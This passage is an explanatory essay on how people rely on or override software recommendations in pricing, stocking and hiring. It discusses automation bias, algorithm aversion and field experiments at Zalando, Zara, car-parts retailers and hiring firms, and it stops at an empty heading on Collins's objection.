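# Reliance on machine recommendations in economic decisions: dependence and the loss of human judgement

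## What it means to rely on a machine's recommendation

Firms, banks, landlords, insurers and public offices now make many routine decisions in two steps. Software makes a *recommendation*, which may be a price, a score, a quantity or a yes or no, and a person with the formal authority to decide accepts or changes it. A change is an *override*, and the share of recommendations that people accept unchanged is the *adherence rate*. This arrangement may make organisations dependent in new ways and weaken the judgement of the people who make the final decision. But overrides are a serious concern too, because people who overrule a good system often make its decisions worse.

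Every afternoon, a screen shows the manager of a supermarket bakery how many loaves to order for the next day. On Thursday the figure is 240, close to last week's, and she accepts it. An onlooker can't tell whether she has done well. The software probably draws on more sales history than she could remember, so accepting may be right. But she may know that roadworks will close the car park on Friday morning, which nobody has entered in the system. If so, she has *private information*, meaning relevant information that the software lacks, and this is one of the best reasons for having a person there.

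### Deference, skill erosion and dependence

Worries about a manager like this one tend to run together three conditions that need different evidence and different remedies.

*Deference* is following a recommendation because a machine made it, whether or not that is wise. A supermarket manager who defers to the ordering software this Thursday could stop next Thursday. *Skill erosion* is the loss of the ability to do or check a task because a machine has been doing it. After five years of pressing accept, the manager may look at a recommended order of 240 and have no idea whether 150 would be more sensible. Telling her to pay closer attention won't help much at that point, because she has nothing to compare the number with. *Dependence* is an organisation's inability to decide acceptably without the system, because its skills, staffing, rules or contracts are built around it. The supermarket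 chain may have cut the hour a day that managers used to spend on orders, or signed with a supplier that takes orders only from the software.

Deference, dependence and loss of skill can each occur without the others. A baker with twenty years' experience can follow every recommendation the software makes for a month and forget nothing. A bakery chain can depend on software even if its managers change the recommended numbers every day, because correcting a number takes far less time than producing one from scratch.

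Deference, skill erosion and dependence also require different evidence. A log of accepted recommendations is, at best, evidence of deference. Detecting skill erosion requires testing people without the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. Dependence becomes apparent when the system fails or the organisation tries to stop using it.

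### Meehl and the case for the formula

The argument that experts should defer to a formula is older than the worry that they defer too much. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or statistical rules better predict such things as whether a prisoner will reoffend or an applicant will do well in law school. He considered cases where both have the same facts about the person and there are only a few possible outcomes. The expert combines the facts informally, while the rule relies on how often similar cases turned out one way or the other. Meehl concluded that the rule would never do worse than the expert.

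*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study that Meehl found, by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, scored each 0 or 1, and added up the scores. Of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable factors, one reoffended. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess compared his total scores with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. For men judged unlikely to violate parole, the psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the scores. For men judged likely to violate it, the psychiatrists were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the scores. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while Burgess's method produced a forecast for every man.

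Later reviews also found that mechanical methods beat experts far more often than they lost to them, though the two often did about equally well. Recht reports that Grove and colleagues, in 2000, reviewed 136 comparisons and found the mechanical method ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two roughly level in 48%, and the expert clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues, in 2006, found that 52% of 48 comparisons favoured the statistical method and 10% favoured the expert.

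Recht's explanation is that the terms of the contest nearly settle the result. Group together all the people whose recorded data are identical, and let f be the share of the group for whom the event happens. A forecaster who has only those data must give everyone in the group the same prediction, p. If S(p, 1) is the score when the event happens and S(p, 0) the score when it doesn't, the group's average score is

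f × S(p, 1) + (1 − f) × S(p, 0).

The best prediction p therefore depends only on the frequency f and the scoring method. If the score is the squared gap between prediction and outcome, the best p is f. An expert who has the same data and is judged on the average score can at most match a rule that has the frequencies right. The rule depends on the future resembling the past, and Recht stresses how often it does not. Rules become outdated as populations change, and some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they lose their validity within years.

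Meehl gave a famous example of when an expert might be right to overrule a statistical prediction. An actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Meehl accepted that experts may spot such exceptions, but he proposed counting how often they are right when they claim to have spotted one. If they are right less often than the table, "we would be well advised to ignore" their exceptions.

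This test is fair but demanding, and it differs from most of the contests that supported Meehl's case, in which an expert and a rule worked separately from the same information. The bakery manager can see the rule's answer and also knows about the roadworks. Seventy years of evidence that formulas beat experts gives good reason to doubt her hunches about ordinary Fridays, but it is much less relevant to her judgement about the closed car park.

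### Automation bias

A person who may overrule a machine also has to notice when to do it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this is hard. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied industrial plants in which machines ran the process and operators watched, ready to take over. She pointed out that skills fade when people do not use them, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. She suspected that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running the process manually, which their successors would not have.

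Monitoring a machine is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also argued that if a plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge those decisions, the operator has "an impossible task". That seems right when both work from the same data, but it is too strong when the operator has information the computer lacks.

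Psychologists later called the resulting failure *automation bias*, which means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence supports, so that its errors pass unnoticed. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The bakery manager makes this error if she overlooks the empty shelves because the screen shows no warning about a failed delivery. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation even though other information at hand contradicts it, as the manager does if she orders the 2,400 loaves shown on the screen.

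The classic experiment is reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what is evidently the same study in more detail. Eighty students performed a simple simulated flight task. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button when they passed points on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other instruments never did. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more.

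Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed an average of 3.92 out of six (about 65%), even though accurate instruments were on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The students estimated the aid's reliability at around 81%, below the true figure of 94%, so blind faith does not explain this very well. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists Skitka's explanations, including that people take mental shortcuts and that they make less effort when they share a task, even with a computer.

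The magazine also describes a simulator trial in which pilots received a false engine-fire alert. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, yet on a questionnaire afterwards the same pilots said that such an alert was not enough by itself to diagnose a fire. Professionals' reports that they check a machine's recommendations, even when sincere, are weak evidence that they do.

Over all 100 events in the student experiment, the NASA report gives the aided students 88.67 correct responses and the unaided students 83.68. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, but this was true only of the events where the aid failed, where the margin was wide. The aid led to about eleven more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. At those rates, it would have stopped helping overall once it failed on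 roughly one event in five, assuming the students did not become warier of a less reliable machine. So a group can show severe automation bias and still do better with the machine than without it, though it would do better still if its members also checked the gauges.

More recent studies have found the same bias with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers evidence on AI-assisted decisions in several settings, including medical diagnosis, and the strength of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. An employer who lets staff accept a recommendation with one click but makes them fill in a form to override it should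 therefore expect them to follow more recommendations, whatever they think of the software. The report mentions "reliance drills", which test whether employees rely too heavily on a system, as one possible remedy. It calls the idea that such failures add up across institutions "highly speculative" for now.

### Algorithm aversion

People also make the opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, which is rejecting a machine's advice that one would have accepted from a person, or that is better than one's own judgement. The behaviour is older than the term. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion*. They found that after seeing an algorithm and a human forecaster make the same mistake, people lose confidence in the algorithm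 faster, even when they have seen it outperform the human. This would be costly in a bakery, where every forecast is a little wrong every day and the manager sees the leftover bread.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Reluctance to rely on machines is therefore not a general dislike of them. The results are compatible with such reluctance if people start out well disposed to a machine and turn against it after watching it fail. This explanation is plausible, but it would not cover every case.

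Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. Letting staff override software can therefore help get them to accept it, whether or not this improves their decisions. An organisation that allows overrides for this reason may care little whether staff use them well.

### When an override helps

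Meehl's proposal to count how often the exceptions succeed turns into simple arithmetic when the decision is a yes or a no. Let the machine be right with probability m. Let the person override a share r of all cases, and let q be the share of those overrides that hit a machine error. With only two possible answers, an override always turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. The person thus repairs a share rq of all cases and spoils a share r(1 − q), and the accuracy of the two together is

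m + rq − r(1 − q) = m + r(2q − 1).

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, 800 of them right, and a manager overrides 100. If 30 of those 100 were wrong, she corrects 30 decisions and spoils 70, and accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. If 70 were wrong, accuracy rises to 84%. Overrides improve accuracy when more than half of the overridden recommendations are wrong, and reduce it when fewer than half are.

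Getting half of all overrides to fall on the machine's errors is harder than it looks. If a manager chose which cases to override at random, on average only 20% of her overrides would fall on errors, since that is how often the machine is wrong. The manager with q = 0.30 does better than chance, so she has some sense of where the machine goes wrong, but her overrides still make the results worse. The task gets harder as the machine improves. If it is right 95% of the time, it makes only 50 errors in 1,000 cases, so a manager who overrides 100 cases can at best break even, and only by catching every error.

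The formula assumes that all mistakes are equally costly, which they often aren't. If repairing an error saves four times what spoiling a good decision costs, overrides produce a net gain once q exceeds 0.20. The formula also doesn't apply directly to prices and quantities, where a person may correct in the right direction but go too far. It covers only a single desk, so it leaves out shared error, where many organisations make the same mistake at once because they use the same or similar systems.

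Even so, the example shows how little we can learn from an adherence rate. Both managers accept 90% of recommendations, yet one finishes eight percentage points ahead of the other. If they had accepted every recommendation, both would have finished at 80%, which would have improved one manager's result and lowered the other's by discarding good judgement. Automation bias would produce a high adherence rate, but so would good sense in someone with nothing to add to a good machine. To distinguish between them, we need to know how good the overrides were and how many of the errors people let through could have been caught with the information they had. Skitka and her colleagues could count those errors because they had planted them.

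Such an exact count is seldom possible in a workplace, because the outcome of the rejected option usually stays unknown. If a loan officer grants a loan that the software would have refused, the borrower's repayments eventually show whether the officer was right. But if the officer refuses a loan that the software would have granted, the bank has no repayments to check and may never learn whether the override was a good one.

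## Retail prices and stock: managers who may overrule the software

A retailer can find out what would have happened without an override by running an experiment. Managers propose changes as usual, and the company randomly chooses which to apply and which to block, then compares sales and profits. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion shop where three of the four authors worked.

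### How Zalando sets a discount

Zalando first sells a product at full price and later sets its discount weekly, anywhere from 0% to 70%. For every product in every country, a model predicts how many units will sell in the coming week at each of 15 discount levels. An optimisation program then chooses the discounts with the highest expected profit, given the available stock and a revenue target.

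Zalando also limits the program with guardrails, which cap the size of the discount and the change in price from one week to the next. Without them, the program might cut a price drastically because of an unreliable forecast. Such forecasts are common in fashion retail because most products sell little in any given week and fashions rarely last long enough to build up much sales history.

Category managers see the resulting prices and may override them. Each manages one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and follows its trends closely. But they can only lower a price, and their discount applies in every country, whereas the program sets a separate discount for each country.

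Finally, a pricing manager in each country approves or rejects the overrides in batches that can contain thousands of products. The pricing managers check whether the total discounting fits their country's budget, and do not look at individual prices. So only one of the two people involved in an override considers whether a particular dress should be cheaper.

During the study period, overrides accounted for about 7% of daily price observations, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. The average category has about 39,000 products and the program's price takes effect unless someone changes it, so managers probably never looked at most of the prices. The implied adherence rate of around 93% therefore doesn't measure how often managers agreed with the program.

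### What happened when Zalando blocked overrides

For its first experiment, Zalando cautiously tested only the worse half of the managers' overrides, which it ranked by how the predicted profit margin at the manager's price compared with the margin at the program's price. This left about 32,900 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, the company blocked the overrides for a random selection of these products and let the rest go ahead. It assigned similar products to the same group so that customers switching between them would not distort the comparison. The category managers did not know about the experiment.

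Blocking these overrides raised prices by roughly a third. Sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The percentage rise in profit was so large partly because profit was small where the overrides went ahead. There, one half of the tested items made a profit overall and the other half made a loss, which partly offset it. Discounts also varied more between countries when the program's prices were kept, which supports the authors' suspicion that using a single discount for all of Europe was part of the problem.

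The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days. This time Zalando blocked every override in the treated group, whatever its predicted quality. The table shows the effects of blocking on the items that had an override.

| Overrides blocked | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: predicted worse half only | −60% | +237% |
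| Second experiment: all overrides | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: predicted worse half | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: predicted better half | −51% | −32% |

Across all products, the great majority of which no manager had overridden, revenue fell by an estimated 3.7% and profit by 3.6%, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The clear fall in revenue therefore applies only to the overridden items. The profit estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 2%.

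The experiments tested different overrides, which can explain why they seem to disagree about whether managers should be allowed to interfere. Suppose managers make 100 overrides, of which the worse 50 lose €10 each and the better 50 earn €12 each. A company that blocks only the worse 50 gains €500. If it blocks all 100, it also gives up €600, and the net loss of €100 is easy to miss among normal changes in sales. The second experiment's results for the better half of overrides fit this account, because profit on those items fell by about a third when Zalando blocked the overrides.

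Huelden and colleagues conclude that a company should use the predicted difference in margin to block bad overrides and let good ones through. Zalando already had the tools to calculate that difference, so such a filter would cost little. The case for it is weaker than the first experiment suggests, though. The worse half in the second experiment contained the same kind of overrides, yet blocking them raised profit by only about 11%, which could be chance. They attribute this to the smaller sample, which may explain why they could not rule out zero effect, but does not explain a drop from 237% to 11%. The odd base in the first experiment probably accounts for some of the gap, and the experiments also ran at different times and in different sets of countries.

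Both were also short. Two weeks of profits may not reflect the cost of holding out for a better price, because a jacket that keeps its price this week and doesn't sell may need a bigger discount next month. Category managers told the researchers that they often cut prices because they feared being left with too much stock.

It is also somewhat circular to use a forecast to judge the person correcting it. If the forecast already favoured the manager's price, the program could have been expected to choose that price itself. The paper's proposed explanation is that guardrails prevented the program from making large cuts even when its own forecast favoured them, while managers were free to make them. On this account, some of the most profitable overrides relied on no private information that was missing from the data. The managers contributed the confidence to exceed a limit that existed because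 nobody fully trusted the forecast.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. If it is right, selective blocking has a weakness. When a manager notices a trend that is not yet in the sales data, the price she proposes will look bad under a forecast that omits the trend, and the filter would tend to block it. The filter may still be worth having if such cases are rare compared with ordinary misjudgements, but a company that uses one should let a few of the worst-ranked overrides through at random to see how many succeed.

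### Car parts: when managers know more than the sales history

It is easier to see where private information comes from in the trade in replacement car parts, because some parts have been selling for decades and others are new. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a retailer whose software decided which parts to remove from stores. Its merchants, the staff in charge of the product range, could override those decisions. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but they increased it for parts whose sales were still taking off and reduced it for mature and declining parts.

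This is to be expected if the software learns from past sales. When a brake pad has sold steadily for fifteen years, its sales history contains nearly everything useful for predicting demand, and a merchant who departs from it is mostly guessing. A part for a recent car model has little sales history, but the merchant may know from a supplier, or from the number of such cars on the road, that demand is about to rise.

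A more recent experiment found the opposite overall. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) compared full automation with a system in which merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the demand forecast before an algorithm used it to decide on stock. The merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92% on average.

A merchant can be good at estimating demand but bad at calculating how much stock that demand justifies in hundreds of shops. In the 2020 experiment, merchants overruled the algorithm's decision, while in the later one they corrected an input and left the calculation to the algorithm. This may explain why the results differ, but neither experiment compared the two arrangements directly, and differences in the products or software could also be responsible.

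The later experiment covered 17,476 parts and 24 merchants, who changed the forecasts for most of the parts they handled, including around four in five of the established parts. Kesavan and colleagues show in their web appendix that almost all of the benefit came from the fifth of parts with the highest gross margins, which brought in about 83% of the total margin. For several groups of low-margin parts, the software did slightly better alone. Merchants may well have taken more care over the parts that mattered most to the business. They also greatly improved the forecasts for growth-stage parts, although these made up only 3% of the range.

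The appendix also sets out a test of when adjustments to a quantity help, which the simple formula for yes-or-no overrides could not provide. Let e be the error in the software's forecast and a the merchant's adjustment. After the adjustment, the error is e + a, and its variance, which measures how widely errors scatter, is

var(e) + var(a) + 2 cov(e, a).

Merchants' knowledge helps through the last term, which is negative when they tend to raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high. But var(a) is positive whenever they adjust different parts by different amounts, so their adjustments also add scatter. They reduce the scatter of the errors only if −2 cov(e, a) is larger than var(a).

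If the software's forecast for a part is 10 units too low, a merchant improves it by adding fewer than 20 units. If she adds 25, the forecast is 15 units too high, which is worse than before even though she was right to raise it.

In the experiment, the variance of the merchants' adjustments, var(a), was about 2,361, and their covariance with the software's errors, cov(e, a), was about −2,065. The merchants' knowledge reduced the variance of the forecast errors by twice the covariance, or about 4,130, but the scatter in their adjustments added 2,361. The adjustments still improved the forecasts, though the scatter cancelled more than half of the benefit. If the adjustments had matched the software's errors only half as well, they would have increased the variance. The paper also stresses that a better forecast may not raise profit, because an error costs much more on some parts than on others.

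Another study of a car-parts retailer suggests how often managers misjudge when to override the software. In FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole summarise their research on a company that supplies nearly half a million parts, of which an average shop can hold about 25,000. A model recommends what each shop should stock, and a handful of managers may override it. In the product category studied, managers overrode 48% of the recommendations. The researchers classed 38% of all decisions as overrides that managers probably should not have made, which would mean that about four out of five overrides were mistakes. In another 10% of decisions, managers accepted a recommendation that they might have improved.

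The article is more favourable to managers than these figures suggest. It argues that their judgement adds value where the model has little history to learn from or demand is volatile, and that managers sense this, since they override somewhat more often in those cases. But the odds of an override were only 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one. Managers overruled nearly half of all recommendations, so they were not intervening only where they knew more.

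Some of the overrides had little to do with what the managers knew. The power to override also gave other people a reason to pressure them. According to the managers, the owners of independent shops watched their cash more closely than the company's own shops did, and saw the model as a ploy to sell them more parts. When managers overrode a recommendation, they reduced the stock 7% of the time for the company's shops and 37% of the time for independent ones. The researchers found that the reductions for independent shops were worse decisions, because the missing parts would often have sold.

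### Zara: why managers cut prices too soon

Managers also depart from recommendations because they are pursuing a different goal from the one the software was designed for, sometimes without realising it. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined this at the Spanish fashion chain Zara, using data from clearance sales between 2010 and 2013. The data are old, so the adherence rates are a poor guide to how managers treat software today, but the study is unusually informative about why managers depart from recommendations.

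A clearance sale at Zara lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Each week the manager responsible for a country decides how far to mark down each price category, such as all the basic tops that currently cost €14.95. A price that has been cut cannot go back up, and two categories that reach the same price stay together for the rest of the sale. Before the software arrived, managers' rule of thumb was to cut a price if the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, or if the cut would merge two categories and leave fewer decisions to make.

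The software was designed to maximise total revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. If a shop can sell 80 shirts at €20 or all 100 at €15, the higher price brings in €1,600 and the lower one €1,500. A manager who sees the 20 leftover shirts may still feel she has failed.

Zara expected its managers to follow the software's recommendations voluntarily, because a 2008 pilot in two countries had raised clearance revenue by 5.8% and the company paid managers in proportion to revenue. Many managers overrode them anyway. In the winter sale of 2010, the adherence rate was 61% in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46% in countries where franchise partners ran them. The software's median recommended markdown for a given week was zero, while managers chose a median of about 20%.

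When managers overrode the software, they followed their old rule of thumb. The chance of an override rose by about one percentage point for each extra week the stock would take to run out. In countries with Zara's own shops, it also rose by 2.6 points for each additional price category managers had to handle. These managers seem to have coped with the extra work by going back to the method they knew. Franchise managers, however, became slightly more likely to accept the recommendations when they had more prices to set, so a heavier workload can apparently either increase or reduce reliance on the software.

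The screen may have encouraged the old habits, because it showed the weeks of remaining stock as prominently as the earlier paper reports had. In 2011 Zara added a measure of revenue from the clearance sale, expressed as a share of what the initial stock would have fetched at full price. This had no clear effect on adherence. In 2012 it added the same manager's figure from the same week of the previous year, and adherence among franchise managers rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to adherence among managers of Zara's own shops. The researchers suggest that the revenue measure meant little to managers until they had something to compare it with.

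That comparison was not a proper experiment, because Zara changed everyone's screen at once and the managers who served as the comparison group had helped to design the changes. Adherence rose most, by about 15 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the fewest recommendations, and fell by about 5 points among those who had followed the most. Some of that pattern would probably have appeared without the new screen, because people with extreme results in one season tend to be closer to the average in the next.

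A higher adherence rate also does not mean that decisions improved. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), a summary from the business school where Sáez de Tejada Cuenca teaches, reports that managers who departed from the advice more often earned less revenue. That correlation is real, but countries differ in many other ways. The study assumes that the software's prices were best on average, which the pilot supports, and does not check which individual overrides improved results. Given Zalando's second experiment, some probably did. Zara's better screen may therefore have persuaded managers to give up some good overrides along with the bad ones.

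### What a company loses if it abolishes overrides

Zillow, the American property website, is often cited as a warning about trusting a pricing model. Its Zillow Offers business bought houses at prices based on the model's estimates and resold them. In November 2021 the company announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had just written down the value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. The home-buying segment lost about $881 million in 2021.

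Zillow's losses are much better established than the common explanation that the company stopped listening to its own experts. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, staff with full power to correct the offers might have misjudged prices too. Showing that overrides would have saved the business would require a list of the offers that staff wanted to lower and the prices those houses later fetched. Zalando obtained the equivalent for clothes by experiment. Zillow's losses show how much wrong prices can cost a company that buys thousands of houses, but without such a list they are weak evidence about who would have set better prices.

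The retail studies show more clearly what knowledge would be lost. Category managers at Zalando noticed shifts in fashion before these showed up in the sales figures, and car-parts merchants could anticipate demand for products with hardly any past sales. This knowledge is valuable because it is new or hard to express as data, so a company cannot collect it once and load it into the software.

A company can still use its employees' judgement in other ways. Merchants who correct a forecast, as in the 2025 experiment, contribute what they know about demand without setting the final stock level. A company can also build a model of its staff. Huelden and colleagues cite work by Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, who built an automated version of a firm's salespeople from their past pricing decisions and found in a field experiment that its recommendations increased profits. Such a model can capture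 how a salesperson usually responds to a hesitant customer and apply it more consistently than she does, but it lacks what she learns from new conversations with customers.

A permanent ban on overrides might also leave managers knowing less about the market. Zalando's category managers kept watching it during the experiments because they did not know that the company was blocking their prices. If they had known, they would have had much less reason to look. None of these studies lasted long enough, or told the managers enough, to measure that loss. A company that abolished overrides after a successful two-week trial could therefore save money at first and find out only later that its managers no longer noticed what had made their best overrides worthwhile.

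Some of those things require no expertise. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe two failures of software that set prices automatically by tracking competitors. In one, a textbook was listed at $23 million. In the other, thousands of products were priced at a penny, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Automatic limits on price changes would catch many such errors, but someone has to set those limits in advance. A manager can recognise an absurd price that nobody thought to rule out, provided she is still looking at the prices and has the power to change them.

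## Hiring: recruiters and managers given a score

Zalando could judge its managers' overrides by blocking some of them and counting the sales. Employers rarely have that option, because they seldom learn how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, judged overrides indirectly, comparing managers who often overruled a hiring test with managers who seldom did by how long their hires stayed.

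### A job test that managers could overrule

The study covers 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The researchers could not name the job, but they compare it to data entry and call-centre work, where each person does one task alone.

The firms bought an online test from an outside company. Applicants answered questions about their computer skills, personality, reasoning and how they would handle situations at work. An algorithm then gave each applicant a colour, based on the answers that had best predicted earlier workers' performance. Green meant high potential (48% of applicants), yellow meant moderate potential (32%) and red was the lowest rating (20%). Human resources managers saw the colour alongside the CV and the interview. The firms encouraged them to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred.

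The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms, because new workers spent their first weeks in paid training and half of those who left did so within 99 days. The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, which let the researchers separate its effect from general trends. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. Managers still had the final say, so this is the gain from the test as they used it.

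To measure overrides, the researchers counted every case in which a manager hired someone while passing over an applicant with a better colour. They called these cases exceptions. Let Y and R be the numbers of yellow and red applicants hired, and g and y the numbers of green and yellow applicants passed over. The exception rate is

[Y × g + R × (g + y)] ÷ the largest value this sum could have taken.

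Suppose five greens and five yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. She passed over four greens to hire the yellow, which makes four exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made ten, the most possible, so her exception rate is 40%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

Managers might make exceptions because they have private information, such as a promising interview. They might also misread the interview, or like an applicant for reasons unrelated to the job. Hoffman and colleagues write the manager's payoff from a hire as (1 − k)a + kb, where a is the worker's value to the firm, b is anything else that attracts the manager, and k is the weight she gives b. If k is zero, managers make exceptions only when they know something useful, so those who make more exceptions should hire better people. If they hire worse people, some of the exceptions must come from bias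 or error.

The data showed the second pattern. Among managers at the same site with similar mixes of applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or about ten percentage points, made hires who left roughly 6% sooner. A firm staffed by managers who rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) would have kept its workers about 15% longer than one staffed by managers who often did (the 90th).

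The researchers checked whether managers who made many exceptions had simply had unusually weak green applicants. They looked at people whom a manager passed over one month but who started work in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers also checked whether managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. Using output per hour for some 62,000 workers, they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

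The result still calls for caution because the study did not randomly assign which managers would make exceptions, and the researchers could see who was hired but not who had turned down an offer. A manager whose green applicants all declined would appear to have ignored the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. Tenure is also a narrow measure, since someone who leaves a call centre after two months for a better job counts as a bad hire. The managers did not usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

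The test was a scored questionnaire, much simpler than modern AI, but both raise the question of whether managers know more than the score. The study gives a fairly strong reason to doubt frequent overrides in simple jobs. It does not show that the best number of overrides is zero, because even the managers who followed the score most closely made some. Hoffman and colleagues mention later theoretical work by Frankel, who found that an employer may do best by capping the number of overrides. A cap gives a manager a reason to save her overrides for the applicants she is surest about.

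### Can better AI make recruiters try less?

One problem is managers who overrule a score too often. Another, which Dell'Acqua raises in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, is recruiters who stop thinking because the score is usually right. He argues that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions because it gives people less reason to make an effort.

In his model, a job candidate is either suitable or unsuitable. The AI gives a signal, from which the recruiter works out the probability P that the candidate is suitable. She can follow the AI at no cost, or study the application, which costs C and always reveals the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, so studying is worth 1 − C, while following the AI is worth P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. She therefore studies the application only when P lies between C and 1 − C.

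Suppose C is 0.2. If a weak AI leaves her 70% sure about every candidate, she studies them all and makes no mistakes. If a better AI makes her 90% sure, she stops studying and gets one in ten wrong. With a perfect AI she again makes no mistakes, so her accuracy first falls and then rises as the AI improves.

In this example the recruiter prefers the better AI, which gives her 0.9 instead of 0.8. The loss falls on an employer who cares more about mistakes than she does, and who might fix the problem by paying her more for accuracy. The model also depends heavily on the assumption that effort always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua says the same tension would exist if effort merely improved accuracy, but that is true only if a recruiter who makes an effort is more accurate than the AI alone.

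To test the theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters and gave each of them 44 applications for a job as a software engineer. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters had to judge only mathematical ability and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. He told them how accurate their AI was and let them practise on the first 12 applications, with feedback.

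The table covers the remaining 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Each group's figure is the average for recruiters without AI plus the group's estimated difference from that average. The last column combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, on a scale from 1 (certain and wrong) to 10 (certain and right).

| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions | Score with confidence |
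|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| About 75% | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| About 85% | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than recruiters with the 85% AI. This is the clearest result in the experiment, but it only partly fits the theory. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so there is little sign that good advice made them lazy. The weaker AI slowed people down, which the model does not predict, because in the model a recruiter never works harder with an AI than without one. These recruiters may have needed the extra time to decide what to do when the recommendation clashed with their own opinion. The other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, did not differ significantly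 between the two groups.

The evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions is thinner. Its users were ahead by one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would appear about half the time if the two AIs were equally helpful. On the scale that includes confidence, the gap was larger and borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Dell'Acqua found that the benefit of the weaker AI came mostly from experienced recruiters, who were more inclined to trust their own judgement, a habit that hurt them when their AI was almost perfect.

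### Collins's objection

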